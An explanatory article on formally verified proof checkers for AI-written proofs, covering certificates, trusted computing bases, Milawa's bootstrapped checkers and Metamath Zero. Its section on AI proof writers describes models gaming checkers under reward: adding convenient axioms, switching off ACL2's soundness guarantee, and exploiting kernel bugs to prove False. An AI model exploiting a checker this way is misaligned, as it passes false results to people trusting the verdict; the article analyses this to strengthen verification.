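# Formally verified proof checkers for AI-generated proofs: how they are built and what must still be trusted

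## What a proof checker does and what must be trusted

A proof checker is a program that reads a statement and a proposed proof of it, and accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of a fixed logic. Mathematicians use proof checkers to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to confirm that chips and critical software meet their specifications. The checker is usually the kernel, or innermost part, of a proof assistant, a larger system such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or HOL4 in which people write formal proofs with much automated help. In a formally verified checker, soundness (the property that the checker accepts only true or validly derived statements) is itself a theorem about the checker's code, and a machine has checked the theorem's proof.

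The subject has become pressing because AI systems now write formal proofs in bulk. When OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, it posted a Lean proof with the human-readable one, and Cook notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that other recent AI results in mathematics were released the same way. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how an AI agent wrote 7,800 lines of Rocq proof in about four days, for one stage of a compiler. A comparable proof had taken the essay's author several months by hand. Few people will ever read those lines closely, and the essay argues that nobody has to, because the user trusts the specification and the proof checker, not the model. Researchers working on verified checkers study what that trust includes and how much of it a further proof can remove.

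### Certificates

The division of labour between producing an answer and checking it predates its use for AI-generated proofs. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls an algorithm "certifying" if it returns, with each answer y to an input x, a certificate w that a simple program can use to confirm that y is the right answer for x. This program, the checker, takes x, y and w and accepts only if w proves the answer.

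Their first example is testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices can be coloured red and green so that every edge joins a red vertex to a green one. An ordinary program outputs only "yes" or "no", and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also outputs the colouring with a "yes" and a cycle of odd length with a "no". The checker then checks that every edge joins vertices of different colours, or that the cycle lies in the graph and has odd length. Colours must alternate along a cycle, so an odd cycle would give its starting vertex both colours. The user needs to understand only that short argument to accept a "no". The harder fact, that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle, matters only to whoever writes the search program.

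Mehlhorn, in slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, states three formal requirements for a certificate. For a function f, a valid w must exist exactly when y = f(x), the step from "w is valid" to "y = f(x)" must have an elementary proof, and deciding whether w is valid must be trivial. These requirements don't restrict the program that finds y and w, which may be enormous, badly understood or wrong. If it is wrong, the user gets no answer rather than a false one. A small checker can also realistically be formally verified, while the search program cannot. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah reports having worked with colleagues to verify checkers in LEDA, a library of algorithms, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

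A language model can replace the search program without any change to the checker. For a mathematical claim, the certificate is a formal proof.

### A complete checker in miniature

Take a logic whose formulas are letters p, q, r and so on, together with A → B ("if A then B") for any formulas A and B. A valuation assigns true or false to each letter. Under a valuation, A → B is false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise. The logic's only rule, modus ponens, is to infer B from A and A → B.

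A statement for the checker consists of a list H of hypotheses and a goal S. A certificate is a list of numbered lines, each with a formula and a reason. The reason is either "hyp" (the formula is a hypothesis) or "mp i, j" (it follows by modus ponens from lines i and j). With hypotheses p and p → q and the goal q, three lines suffice:

```
1.  p         hyp
2.  p → q     hyp
3.  q         mp 1, 2
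```

The checker is one loop. It rejects as soon as a requirement fails.

```
for each line k, with formula F:
    if the reason is "hyp":
        require that F is in H
    if the reason is "mp i, j":
        require that i < k and j < k
        require that line j has the form X → Y
        require that X equals the formula on line i
        require that Y equals F
require that the last formula equals S
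accept
```

The checker finds lines 1 and 2 of the certificate above among the hypotheses. At line 3, it splits p → q into X = p and Y = q, then matches X with line 1 and Y with line 3. It then confirms that the last formula is the goal and accepts the certificate.

The correctness theorem for this checker is that if it accepts a certificate for S from H, then S is true under every valuation that makes all of H true. We prove this by fixing such a valuation and showing by induction that every line is true. We assume that all lines before line k are true and let F be the formula on line k. If the reason for line k is "hyp", F belongs to H, so it is true under the valuation. If the reason is "mp i, j", lines i and j come earlier and are true, and the checker's comparisons guarantee that line j is the formula on line i, an arrow, and then F. If F were false, line j would have a true left side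 and a false right side, which would make it false. But line j is true, so F is true. Since S is the last line, S is true.

Now delete one requirement, "X equals the formula on line i". The damaged checker still accepts every correct proof, so no amount of testing on correct proofs will expose the fault. But give it the single hypothesis p → p, which is true under every valuation, and this certificate:

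```
1.  p → p     hyp
2.  p         mp 1, 1
```

Line 1 has the form X → Y with Y = p, and the checker doesn't compare X with anything, so it accepts p, which is false under half of all valuations. Any formula can take the place of p, so the checker now accepts every formula, including a contradiction if the logic can express one. Specialists call an accepted contradiction a proof of False, and accepting one is the worst fault a checker can have. (Dropping "i < k" does the same harm by allowing circular proofs, since line 2 could then cite itself with "mp 2, 1".) An attempt to prove the correctness theorem for the damaged program would fail at the missing comparison, because without it the truth of line i has no bearing on X. Real kernels can fail in the same way. Openwall (2026) published a Lean fault caused by a missing check that a structure's name matches the type of a value.

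### The correctness theorem and what it leaves out

The theorem for a serious checker has the same form: for every certificate c and statement S, if the checker accepts c for S, then S holds in the formal semantics of the logic. The proof has two halves. The first, about the code, shows that whenever the checker accepts c for S, S has a derivation in the logic. In *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic*, Chihani, Miller and Renaud state soundness this way, that if their checker succeeds on a certificate for a formula B, then B is a theorem. The second half, about the logic, shows that every statement with a derivation is true.

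The theorem guarantees only that any proof the checker accepts is valid, so a program that rejects everything satisfies it. This is the right guarantee to insist on for AI-written proofs, because a wrong acceptance puts a false result into circulation, which is worse than having to retry after a wrong rejection.

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, splits the problem of belief into two questions. "Is it a theorem?" is formal, and a machine can answer it. "What theorem is it?" asks whether the formal statement has the meaning people attach to it, and no machine can settle that, because one side of the comparison is informal. A correctness theorem for a checker helps with the first question, and even there only in part. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for an accepted statement to be true and that nothing else checks. After someone has proved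 the theorem, the base still contains the following:

- The logic and its axioms. In the toy system, contradictory hypotheses let every goal through, and the theorem still holds, since no valuation makes them all true.
- The meaning of S, including every definition that S uses. Pollack points out that the reader can skip the lemmas and definitions internal to the proof, which may run to megabytes, but has to read the statement, the outstanding assumptions and the definitions behind the statement. The distance between what S formally states and what people take it to claim is the statement gap.
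- The parser and the printer. A person reads a line of text, while the checker works on a tree in memory. If the two do not correspond, acceptance of the tree is no evidence for the text. Pollack complains that discussions of trusted kernels often forget this.
- The compiler. Most correctness proofs concern source code or a model of it, and a processor runs neither. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, gives the example of CompCert, a verified C compiler: its developers wrote most of it in Rocq, but it reaches machine code by way of an OCaml compiler that nobody had verified.
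- The runtime system and the operating system, which manage memory and deliver the files.
- The hardware. Stray particles can flip bits, though engineers have good ways to control that. Pollack's worry is more basic: at the bottom of the stack sits a model of a physical device, and the evidence for the model comes from experiment.
- The prover in which someone proved the correctness theorem.

Pollack treats the last item as the start of a regress. A proof that the whole stack works would be far too long to read, so believing it would require a trusted proof checker, which is what the proof was supposed to provide. Pollack mentions the possibility of checking that proof on a platform simple enough for a person to understand directly, which might end the regress.

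### Two ways to isolate trust

Proof assistants are big programs containing search procedures, simplifiers and libraries that change every week. Nobody could prove all of this code correct, so since the 1970s designers have used two methods to keep most of it outside the trusted base.

The de Bruijn criterion, named after the designer of the early proof language Automath, requires a system to store the complete low-level proof so that a small separate program can check it later. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes the proof document, the script that a person writes, from the proof object, the formal construction that uses only the rules of the logic. In Lean, the elaborator turns the document into the object. The elaborator is large and may have faults, but the kernel checks only its output. A sceptic can write a checker from scratch and then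 has to trust only that program and the logic. Several such checkers exist for Lean. Alongside the reference kernel in C++, Lean (2026) lists nanoda and nanobruijn, both in Rust, and lean4lean, in Lean itself, and invites anyone to submit another. Rocq also has a separate checker, coqchk, which an expert recommends in the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct*. The same reply places Rocq's tactics (programs that build proofs) outside the trusted base, provided that they do not corrupt the memory they share with the kernel.

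Robin Milner developed the LCF architecture in response to a shortage of memory. His first system, Stanford LCF of 1972, ran on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte, and stored proofs filled the memory. His next version kept the theorems but discarded their proofs. It defines a data type "theorem" whose only initial values are the axioms and whose only operations are the inference rules. The type system of the programming language, ML, prevents programs from creating a value of that type in any other way. Therefore, however a tactic works, any theorem it produces must have been derived using those rules.

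The toy checker follows the de Bruijn approach because it reads a finished list of lines. An LCF-style version would be a smaller module that offers two functions. The first would turn a hypothesis into a theorem, and the second would take theorems A and A → B and return the theorem B. The comparison missing from the last example would go inside the second function.

Paulson regards the LCF approach and proof certificates as alternatives, because an LCF system produces no certificate that others could check. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, considers them closer, since a proof in an LCF system exists briefly while the kernel checks it, and it takes little work to make the kernel write each step to a file. The difference does matter for proofs from an untrusted source, because the recipient must run an LCF-style proof script as a program, whereas a stored proof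 is data.

A small kernel can still contain errors. HOL Light, which Harrison built on the LCF approach, has a kernel of about 400 lines with ten inference rules, and some of those lines are subtle. For example, a function might take a Boolean variable x and return a different variable that is also named x but has an undetermined type α. Replacing α with the Boolean type without renaming either variable would merge the two and turn a constant function into the identity function. The kernel has to detect this clash and rename one of the variables. Earlier systems in the HOL family had bugs in steps of this kind.

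### An itemised trusted base

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) built a checker for a real application to find out how small the trusted base could be, and counted every line. The application was proof-carrying code, in which a stranger sends a machine-language program with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. "Safe" means that on a Sparc processor the program never executes an illegal instruction and never accesses memory outside a given range.

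They wrote the logic in LF, a framework in which theorems are types and proofs are terms, so that checking a proof amounts to checking a type. Modus ponens takes one line:

```
imp_e : pf (A imp B) -> pf A -> pf B.
```

Given a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A, the rule yields a proof of B. The type checker checks that both occurrences of A match, which the damaged toy checker failed to do. Such rules belong to the trusted base, because one bad line, such as a constant that counts as a proof of any A, would make the whole system unsound.

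| Part of the trusted base | Lines |
|---|---|
| Logic | 135 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| Sparc instruction encoding | 460 |
| Sparc instruction behaviour | 1,005 |
| Safety predicate | 105 |
| *Specification, in LF* | *1,865* |
| Parser | 428 |
| Type checking and term equality | 167 |
| Building and handling proof graphs | 111 |
| Main program | 54 |
| Input and output | 29 |
| Error messages | 14 |
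| *Checker, in C* | *803* |
| **Total** | **2,668** |

Java virtual machines, which did a similar job at the time, had trusted bases of 50,000 to 200,000 lines. In Appel and colleagues' system, the checking itself takes 167 lines. They remark that an accurate checker is of no use if it checks the wrong theorem, and more than half of their trusted base describes the processor solely to give the safety theorem a definite meaning.

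These sizes resulted from several trade-offs. The group could have eliminated the parser by storing the axioms directly as a graph, but no person could have reviewed the graph's 22,270 nodes. Twelf, the tool in which the group wrote its proofs, lets users omit types and infers them. Trusting that inference would have added about 5,000 lines of ML to the trusted code, and having Twelf write out the missing types would have expanded the specification to 11,000 lines. So the group rewrote the specification by hand with all types explicit, which added 124 lines. For arithmetic, the group enlarged the checker instead, adding 55 lines of C to replace what would have been millions of lines of axioms about particular numbers. Keeping the checker and specification simple made the proofs much larger. A sample proof, a set of lemmas for later use on real programs, had 4.2 million graph nodes, which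 the checker processed in about ten seconds on a computer of the day.

They relied on the program's small size to guard against problems in the layers below the source code. The program calls no library functions and only two operating-system routines, one to read and one to quit. It compiles to about 3,900 Sparc instructions, few enough that a determined person could compare the machine code with the C and find a Trojan horse planted by a malicious compiler.

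They also considered proving the checker sound by machine, but doubted that this would gain much, because any such proof would need a prover and a set of axioms larger than the trusted base it was meant to justify. This is a serious objection to verified checkers, and they supply part of the reply themselves. A correctness proof in Coq or HOL gives someone who has read the 803 lines a further reason to trust them, without enlarging that person's trusted base. The larger prover enters the base only for people who rely on the proof instead of reading the code. Reading is much less practical for a kernel the size of Lean's or Rocq's than for 803 lines of C, so the case for a proof is stronger than the case for reading there.

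### The limit that Gödel's theorem sets

Even a bug-free proof checker cannot be proved fully correct in the logic it checks, if that logic is consistent, has effectively listable axioms, and is strong enough for a modest amount of arithmetic. Suppose a logic L of this strength, with such axioms, proves that whatever its checker accepts is true. Since False is not true, L proves that the checker accepts no certificate for False. The checker accepts every derivation in L, so L has proved that it contains no derivation of False, which means it has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, L can do this only if it is inconsistent, in which case its proof that the checker is correct is worthless.

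The obstacle is entirely in the second half of the correctness theorem, which concerns truth. L can prove that its checker accepts only derivations in L, since that would hold even if L were inconsistent. Proving that the derived statements are true requires assumptions beyond those of L.

Harrison's verification of HOL Light shows that a consistency proof can need little beyond the logic being verified, in this case HOL. Harrison proved two theorems inside HOL Light. The first shows that HOL is consistent, using an additional axiom that provides a much larger universe of sets. This axiom is a theorem of set theory, so it is harmless by that field's standards. The second uses only ordinary HOL to show that HOL without its axiom of infinity, which asserts that an infinite set exists, is consistent. The second result still has practical value because almost all the implementation bugs in the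 HOL family involved renaming variables, and those bugs produce contradictions even without the axiom of infinity. Harrison verified a detailed model of the kernel that left out the rules for introducing definitions.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) also needed extra assumptions to make HOL4 support the step from "φ is provable" to φ itself, which they wanted for systems that replace themselves with successors. The strongest version assumes an infinite hierarchy of very large sets.

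A bug in HOL Light might have let a proof like Harrison's go through even though its conclusion, that HOL Light has no such bug, is false. Harrison answers that it would be an odd coincidence for a bug never seen elsewhere to appear only in that proof, and that a different system, Isabelle/HOL, can recheck a log of the proof.

### When the proof writer is an AI

That answer assumes that faults are accidental, as did much of the older literature. Harrison's 2006 conference slides describe a "robust view" that prover bugs happen but seldom produce apparent proofs of real results. Harrison preferred a stricter standard and noted at least one false proof of a real result. Pollack thought it unlikely that a bug in the compiler or the machine would lead a checker to accept a wrong proof. Appel and colleagues quoted that remark and disagreed, because in computer security the person who sends the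 proof may have studied the checker and written the proof to exploit a weakness in it.

An AI system that earns reward whenever a checker accepts its output is in a similar position, whether or not it has anything like intent. Suppose that one wrong proof attempt in a million triggers a fault in the kernel. A mathematician who makes a few hundred attempts will almost certainly never see it. A training run with ten million wrong attempts should trigger it about ten times, and each time the reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Harrison's coincidence also becomes more likely if an AI writes the soundness proof of a checker and earns reward when the prover accepts it, because training then selects for proofs that exploit bugs in the prover.

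*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay of January 2026, lists ways an AI model could exploit a proof assistant. The model can add an axiom that makes the task easy. In the proof assistant ACL2, it can use a feature that switches off the soundness guarantee, and the essay uses this feature to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. The model can also look for a soundness bug, which would let it prove a false statement. At the time, the public issue tracker of Agda, another proof assistant, showed 9 open and 74 closed issues under the label "false". The writers knew of no case in which an AI's proof of False had misled anyone, though they expected one. One reader replied that, as far as they knew, Lean's kernel had no known holes. That July, a bug in the kernel let through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, according to an account excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem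 for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Even a perfect checker confirms only the conclusion. Chihani and colleagues make this point about their own system, which can take as its certificate a refutation by resolution, a standard method of automated proof. If the kernel accepts the certificate, the formula is a theorem, but the certificate may not be a proper resolution refutation, because the kernel also accepts some sound steps that the official definition of resolution excludes. Similarly, a model may reach a valid proof by insight, blind search or copying, and its prose explanation may have little to do with the proof it submits. The checker gives the same verdict in every case, and that verdict is no evidence for the model's next answer, which needs its own certificate.

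## Milawa: a chain of checkers, each verified by the one before

A checker that a person can read in a few hours accepts only very small steps, which makes its proofs very long. Jared Davis met this problem as a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin. He wanted to combine the automation of ACL2 with the trustworthiness of a tiny kernel. ACL2 could not offer both, because it relied on large search programs whose results no separate kernel checked. *A Trustworthy, Extensible Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2007) lists 30 soundness bugs that ACL2's developers had corrected since 1998.

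The same document shows how long primitive proofs can get. Its primitive proof that if x and y differ, then any z differs from at least one of them fills a page. Lisp builds its data from ordered pairs called conses, and an early version of Davis's proof-writing program needed 790 million of them to prove that fib(2) = 2, where fib computes Fibonacci numbers. A more careful version needed 35,000. But Davis wanted to prove an entire theorem prover correct, and a primitive proof of that would have been far too long for any computer available to him.

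*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a system built by bootstrapping. A small checker checks a proof that a slightly richer checker can be trusted, the richer checker does the same for a still richer one, and so on through eleven levels. The last level is a simplified imitation of ACL2.

### Level 1

Milawa's logic is about Lisp data: natural numbers, symbols, and ordered pairs of these. A formula is an equation between two terms, the negation of a formula, or a disjunction A ∨ B ("A or B"). There are no quantifiers, and a formula with variables claims to hold for all their values. Six of the primitive rules are the following:

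- Propositional schema: conclude ¬A ∨ A, for any A.
- Contraction: from A ∨ A, infer A.
- Expansion: from B, infer A ∨ B.
- Associativity: from A ∨ (B ∨ C), infer (A ∨ B) ∨ C.
- Cut: from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C, infer B ∨ C.
- Instantiation: replace the variables in a proved formula with terms.

Other rules and axioms cover equality, induction, unfolding definitions and calculating with constants (so that 1 + 2 = 3 takes one step).

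The Level 1 checker is 800 lines of Lisp and works much like the toy checker in the previous section. Each step of a proof records a rule, a conclusion, the subproofs that the rule needs, and any extra information, such as a substitution. The checker looks up the rule and runs a short test for it. The rest of the kernel, about 900 lines, is a loop that processes commands to define functions, verify theorems and replace the checker.

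A new function definition becomes an axiom, so the kernel requires a proof that the function terminates on every input. Without this proof, a user could define f(x) = 1 + f(x), which contradicts the theorem that no a equals a + 1.

### One extension, step by step

Suppose a user wants a rule that infers B ∨ A from A ∨ B. Level 1 has no such rule, but it can get the same result by a detour:

```
1.  A ∨ B       given
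2.  ¬A ∨ A      propositional schema
3.  B ∨ A       cut, lines 1 and 2
```

The user first defines a new checker as functions in Milawa's logic, so that theorems can refer to them. For a step labelled "commute or", the new checker requires one subproof with a conclusion of the form A ∨ B, and the step's own conclusion must be B ∨ A. For steps with any other label, it runs the old tests. Level 1's own checker must also be defined in the logic, and the kernel accepts only a definition that matches the kernel's code exactly.

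The next step is to prove that whenever the new checker accepts a proof, Level 1 accepts some proof of the same formula. Davis calls this property fidelity. To prove it, the user writes a "builder", a function that takes a primitive proof of A ∨ B and adds the two steps above. Three lemmas establish that the builder's output is a well-formed proof, that its conclusion is B ∨ A, and that Level 1 accepts it if Level 1 accepts the input.

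Fidelity then follows by induction on the steps of x. Assume that the conclusions of all the subproofs have primitive proofs. If the last step uses an old rule, adding that step to those primitive proofs gives a primitive proof of the conclusion. If it uses the new rule, the builder turns the primitive proof of A ∨ B into one of B ∨ A. The user has to write out this argument in steps that the current checker accepts. (The logic has no "there is", so the claim uses a special function which, by its axiom, returns a primitive proof of a formula whenever one exists. The function appears only in theorems, and any attempt to run it stops with an error.)

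Finally, the user runs the `switch` command with the new function's name. The kernel confirms that the function takes the right four arguments and that its fidelity claim is among the theorems already proved. From then on, the kernel runs the new function on every proof it receives, and the builder has no further work to do. Moore writes in *Milawa* that, in the finished system, the proof for the trusted checker "does not have to be generated", because Davis has proved that it exists.

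Gödel's limit does not block this, since fidelity concerns only which formulas have derivations. But going from the theorem to the switch requires two assumptions. The first is that the compiled Lisp program the kernel runs behaves like the function of the same name in the logic, which is what the theorem is about. Harrison called this kind of move "a glaring leap of faith", in a remark that Myreen and Davis quote in *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover*. Milawa makes the assumption easier to justify by giving the logic and the Lisp dialect the same data and basic functions, and by sending each definition to both. The second assumption is that when the logic proves that a derivation exists, it does exist. Consistency alone would not guarantee this, because a consistent logic can prove that some formula has a derivation when it has none.

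### From Level 2 to Level 11

Davis tried the method on this rule before building the full system. The proofs came to 1.9 GB and took 7.6 hours to check, though the rule saves only one or two steps each time it is used. Nearly all of the proof text was groundwork on arithmetic, lists, formulas and proofs, which later extensions could reuse. The parts more closely related to the new rule came to less than 100 MB.

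The real Level 2 adds 26 propositional rules at once. Including the groundwork, its fidelity proof contains 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 GB. Davis had seriously doubted that anyone could produce a primitive proof of this kind, and he considered this one a landmark. The new rules shorten later proofs. Regrouping (A ∨ B) ∨ C as A ∨ (B ∨ C), for example, takes one step at Level 2 instead of eight at Level 1, each time a proof uses it.

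The upper levels add whole algorithms. The most important is rewriting, which simplifies a goal by using previously proved theorems to replace terms with equal ones. Davis wrote a slow rewriter that records its reasoning in enough detail to construct a proof, and a fast one that keeps no record. He then proved that both always give the same result, which justifies accepting the fast one's answers.

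Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, measured the effect by writing a proof of the same theorem at every level. The theorem is about the component that evaluates terms without variables.

| Level | New kinds of step | Size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules only | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | Propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
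| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Miscellaneous groundwork | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Equalities that follow from assumptions | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Core of case splitting | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Rewriting, with a record of the main steps | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting, without a record | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting, without a record | 58 | 457 |
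| 11 | All remaining tactics | 27 | 163 |

The attempt at Level 1 failed after allocating more than 25 GB of memory. Between Level 2 and Level 11, the proof shrinks by a factor of about 300, and the checking time falls from almost nine hours to under three minutes. These figures would differ for other proofs, because a level helps only proofs that use its new steps. By Level 11, the checker is a theorem prover, and the proof is closer to a set of instructions for it. A single step can make the checker run a whole series of tactics, so the proof takes 8 seconds to write but 163 to check.

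Davis used ACL2 only to plan the fidelity proofs. He then redid them with Milawa's own tactics, which no one yet had reason to trust, and had the system translate each result into a proof that the level below could check. An error in ACL2 or in the tactics could therefore waste time but could not make the kernel accept a false claim.

The work still took much human judgement. At Level 6, Davis's first attempts to verify the case-splitting algorithm all produced proofs of more than 10 billion conses, and one reached 78 billion. A three-way case distinction that spread through every part of the argument made them this large. After he hid it inside a single named function, the proof shrank to 759 million conses. The complete bootstrapping sequence has 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, which originally took up 8.4 GB.

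### Securing the bottom

In 2009, everything above Level 1 had a machine-checked proof, but users still had to trust, without such proofs, that the logic was sound, that the kernel followed it, and that a Common Lisp system ran the kernel correctly. The Lisp system was by far the largest trusted component, since such systems have 15 to 50 MB of source code, compared with 1,700 lines for the kernel. Over the following years, Davis and Magnus Myreen addressed all three points with proofs in HOL4, which has a small LCF-style kernel and a much stronger logic than Milawa's.

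To verify Milawa's logic, Davis and Myreen defined in HOL4 what it means for a formula to be true and proved that every inference rule preserves truth. Milawa allows induction over certain infinite ordinals, so the proof for the induction rule needs the fact that no sequence of these ordinals can decrease forever, which other researchers had already proved in HOL4. Davis and Myreen also proved that a new definition never makes the axioms contradictory, by using the user's termination proof to show that a function satisfying the definition exists. HOL4's logic is strong enough to prove all this directly, whereas Harrison, working on HOL inside HOL, had to add an axiom or remove one.

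In HOL4, the kernel starts out as a long string of characters that a Lisp system reads. Myreen wrote a tool that translates each Lisp function into a HOL function and proves that the two compute the same results. With these translations, he and Davis proved that the Level 1 checker accepts only formulas with a derivation in the logic. They also proved that every command preserves the invariant that all formulas on the kernel's list of theorems have derivations and the checker currently installed is faithful. `switch` is therefore safe, because the fidelity claim that the kernel requires is enough to keep the invariant true for any new checker.

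To replace the Common Lisp system, Myreen and Davis built Jitawa, a Lisp runtime of 8,200 lines of verified x86 machine code. Jitawa has to read a 4 GB proof file and compile new checkers as they arrive, and an earlier verified Lisp interpreter was much too slow for this. Jitawa translates each function into simple instructions for a stack machine. Each instruction is encoded as x86 code that carries it out, so the processor can run the result by jumping to it. They report that the proof about Jitawa is about 30,000 lines long.

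The final theorem combines the three parts. If the Jitawa machine code starts with enough memory and receives the text of Milawa's kernel followed by any input, it either stops with an error message or finishes successfully. If it finishes successfully, every formula it has printed as a theorem is true in the semantics of Milawa's logic.

This theorem would also hold for a runtime that always stopped with an error, but Jitawa completed the whole bootstrapping sequence. This took five days, about eight times as long as on Clozure Common Lisp, a fast unverified system.

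The proof uncovered two minor bugs but no soundness bugs. One was a missing entry in a table of functions, and the other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Both appear in the printed text of Davis's dissertation, which many careful people had read along with the code. Davis and Myreen saw no way to derive a false statement from either. The kernel was written to be obviously correct, yet its readers missed both errors, which is a good argument for not relying on reading alone.

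The theorem still depends on several assumptions:

- HOL4 accepted only valid proofs, and so did the ML system, operating system and hardware under it.
- The HOL4 model of the x86 processor matches real processors. It covers a subset of the instructions, and the developers tested the 64-bit version less thoroughly than its 32-bit predecessor.
- The operating system protects Jitawa's memory and handles input and output correctly. So does a small unverified program, with about 200 lines of C and 200 of assembly, that starts Jitawa.
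- The definitions in the theorem, above all the definition of truth for Milawa formulas, mean what their authors intended.

Davis and Myreen put the total effort, for building and verifying both Milawa and Jitawa, at around four person-years.

### What reflection buys and what it costs

The usual way to shorten certificates is to make the checker do more, which enlarges the trusted code. Appel and colleagues did this when they added arithmetic to their C program. Milawa lets the checker do more without enlarging the trusted code. Case splitting, rewriting and the other Level 11 tactics run inside the checker, but they are not part of the trusted computing base because the kernel has checked a proof about each one. Using a system's theorems about its own proofs in this way is called reflection.

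The method suits Milawa partly because its logic is so weak. Formulas and proofs are ordinary data in this logic, and the checkers are ordinary functions. In an LCF-style system such as HOL4, ML programs outside the logic implement derived rules, so the prover cannot directly reason about them. Researchers proposed similar extension schemes for the Nuprl proof assistant in 1986 and for HOL in 1992, but they told Davis that nobody had implemented either.

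The drawback is that Milawa's logic has no types, no quantifiers and no functions that take other functions as arguments. People have verified processors and compilers in ACL2 under similar restrictions, but much of modern mathematics would be very awkward or impossible to state in Milawa.

Davis suggested that a richer logic might make the upper part of the method easier, since stronger rules give shorter proofs and the chain might need fewer levels. But Davis and Myreen expected the lower part to be considerably more difficult for a mainstream prover. ACL2 has a much larger kernel that bears little relation to its logic, and the HOL systems combine stronger logics with elaborate ML runtimes. Together, these views suggest that most of the work for a modern proof assistant would be in verifying the kernel and whatever runs it.

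High-level certificates are also harder for outsiders to recheck. Anyone can write an independent checker for Level 1 proofs, since the rules are few and simple, but a checker for Level 11 proofs has to reproduce every tactic exactly or repeat the bootstrapping. Moore describes this as a choice between verifying the prover once and checking every step each time. Checking every step leaves a record that a different program can examine later, which would be valuable if one of the assumptions above turned out to be false.

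A user who relies on the soundness proof trusts HOL4 instead of their own reading of the code. This is a good trade when it comes to the runtime, since few users could realistically review a Common Lisp system.

### A new proof format from an AI

One aim of Davis's original proposal was to let outside programs produce higher-level proofs, which might be easier to generate than primitive ones. An AI system could go further and use its own format by submitting a definition of a checker for it, a proof of the checker's fidelity, and then its certificates. No person would have to review the new checker, because the kernel would install it only with the fidelity proof. In most systems, someone has to edit trusted code to support a new format.

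The final theorem holds for every input, including one that an AI model has optimised to break the kernel, so it is well suited to proofs from an untrusted author. User-defined functions in Milawa have no access to Jitawa's print command, so a malicious checker cannot print a false report that a theorem was proved. An attacker would instead have to exploit a failure in one of the assumptions, such as a bug in the C program that starts Jitawa or a difference between the processor and the model of it used in the proof.

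The recipient would still need to set a time limit, because a checker that provably terminates may run for centuries. The recipient should also supply the definitions used in the statement, so that the AI cannot change what the statement means.

Each new format needs a fidelity proof, which is written only once, so adding a format makes little sense for a single theorem and much more for a system that produces thousands of proofs in one field. The first extension takes the most work. An AI starting from Level 11 could use Davis's libraries and tactics, and AI agents already write long, tedious proofs for a machine to check. Milawa predates such agents, so this is a projection from its design, and neither Davis nor Myreen tried it.

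A more limited version of the idea exists in Rocq. Davis describes a procedure by Grégoire and Mahboubi for proving equations between polynomials. They represented polynomials as data, wrote a function that simplifies them, and proved that it never changes a polynomial's meaning. Rocq can then prove an equation by running the function instead of listing algebraic steps. An AI could supply procedures like this without any change to the kernel, but each one covers a single kind of problem and cannot add a general rule of inference, which Milawa's `switch` command can do.

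## Metamath Zero: a proof language designed so that its checker can be verified

Milawa's kernel was simple, but it ran on a Lisp system whose verified replacement took 8,200 lines of machine code. Mario Carneiro started the Metamath Zero project at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, designing the proof language and its checker together so that the checker would be a small stand-alone program whose machine code could be verified. Slides from that year, *x86 verification from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019), give a first rule: "Don't try to formalize anything that wasn't designed to be formalized." The slides list C, ML, Lean, Coq and HOL Light as examples of things that weren't. Carneiro's doctoral thesis, *Metamath Zero* (2022), gives the fullest account of the project's approach.

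### What Metamath leaves unchecked

Metamath Zero builds on Metamath, a proof language that Norman Megill developed in 1990. Metamath has essentially one operation: take a known theorem, replace its variables with expressions, and confirm that its hypotheses have proofs. The language is so simple that people have written at least 17 checkers for it. Metamath's main library, set.mm, contains over 30,000 proofs in set theory.

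Metamath is simple partly because it leaves some things unchecked. It treats a formula as a string of symbols, so the author must choose an unambiguous notation. Suppose an author writes implication without parentheses, and let F be a false statement. Substituting F for p and F → F for q in the axiom p → (q → p) gives the string F → F → F → F. The intended reading, F → ((F → F) → F), is true, but Metamath cannot distinguish it from (F → (F → F)) → F, which is written as the same string. Since F → (F → F) is another instance of the axiom, modus ponens yields F. The set.mm library avoids this with careful parentheses, but no general algorithm can decide whether a grammar of this type is ambiguous.

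Metamath also treats every definition as a new axiom, so a careless definition can introduce a contradiction. Only one of the 17 checkers tests for this. Metamath Zero stores formulas as trees, so the two readings above are different objects, and it has a built-in definition mechanism that cannot add new assumptions.

### The logic

Metamath Zero uses a many-sorted first-order logic, and each file declares most of the logic it needs. Sorts are the kinds of expression, such as formulas and natural numbers, and every expression has exactly one sort. Terms are the basic ways to build expressions. Implication, for example, is a term that takes two formulas and gives a formula. An axiom or theorem has zero or more hypotheses and a conclusion. "Implies" and "and" are not built into the checker, and modus ponens is an axiom like any other.

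Ordinary variables stand for any expression of the right sort. Bound variables, such as the x in "for all x", are names, and only another name can replace them. Without this rule, someone could substitute 0 for x in "for all x, x < x + 1" and get the nonsensical "for all 0, 0 < 0 + 1".

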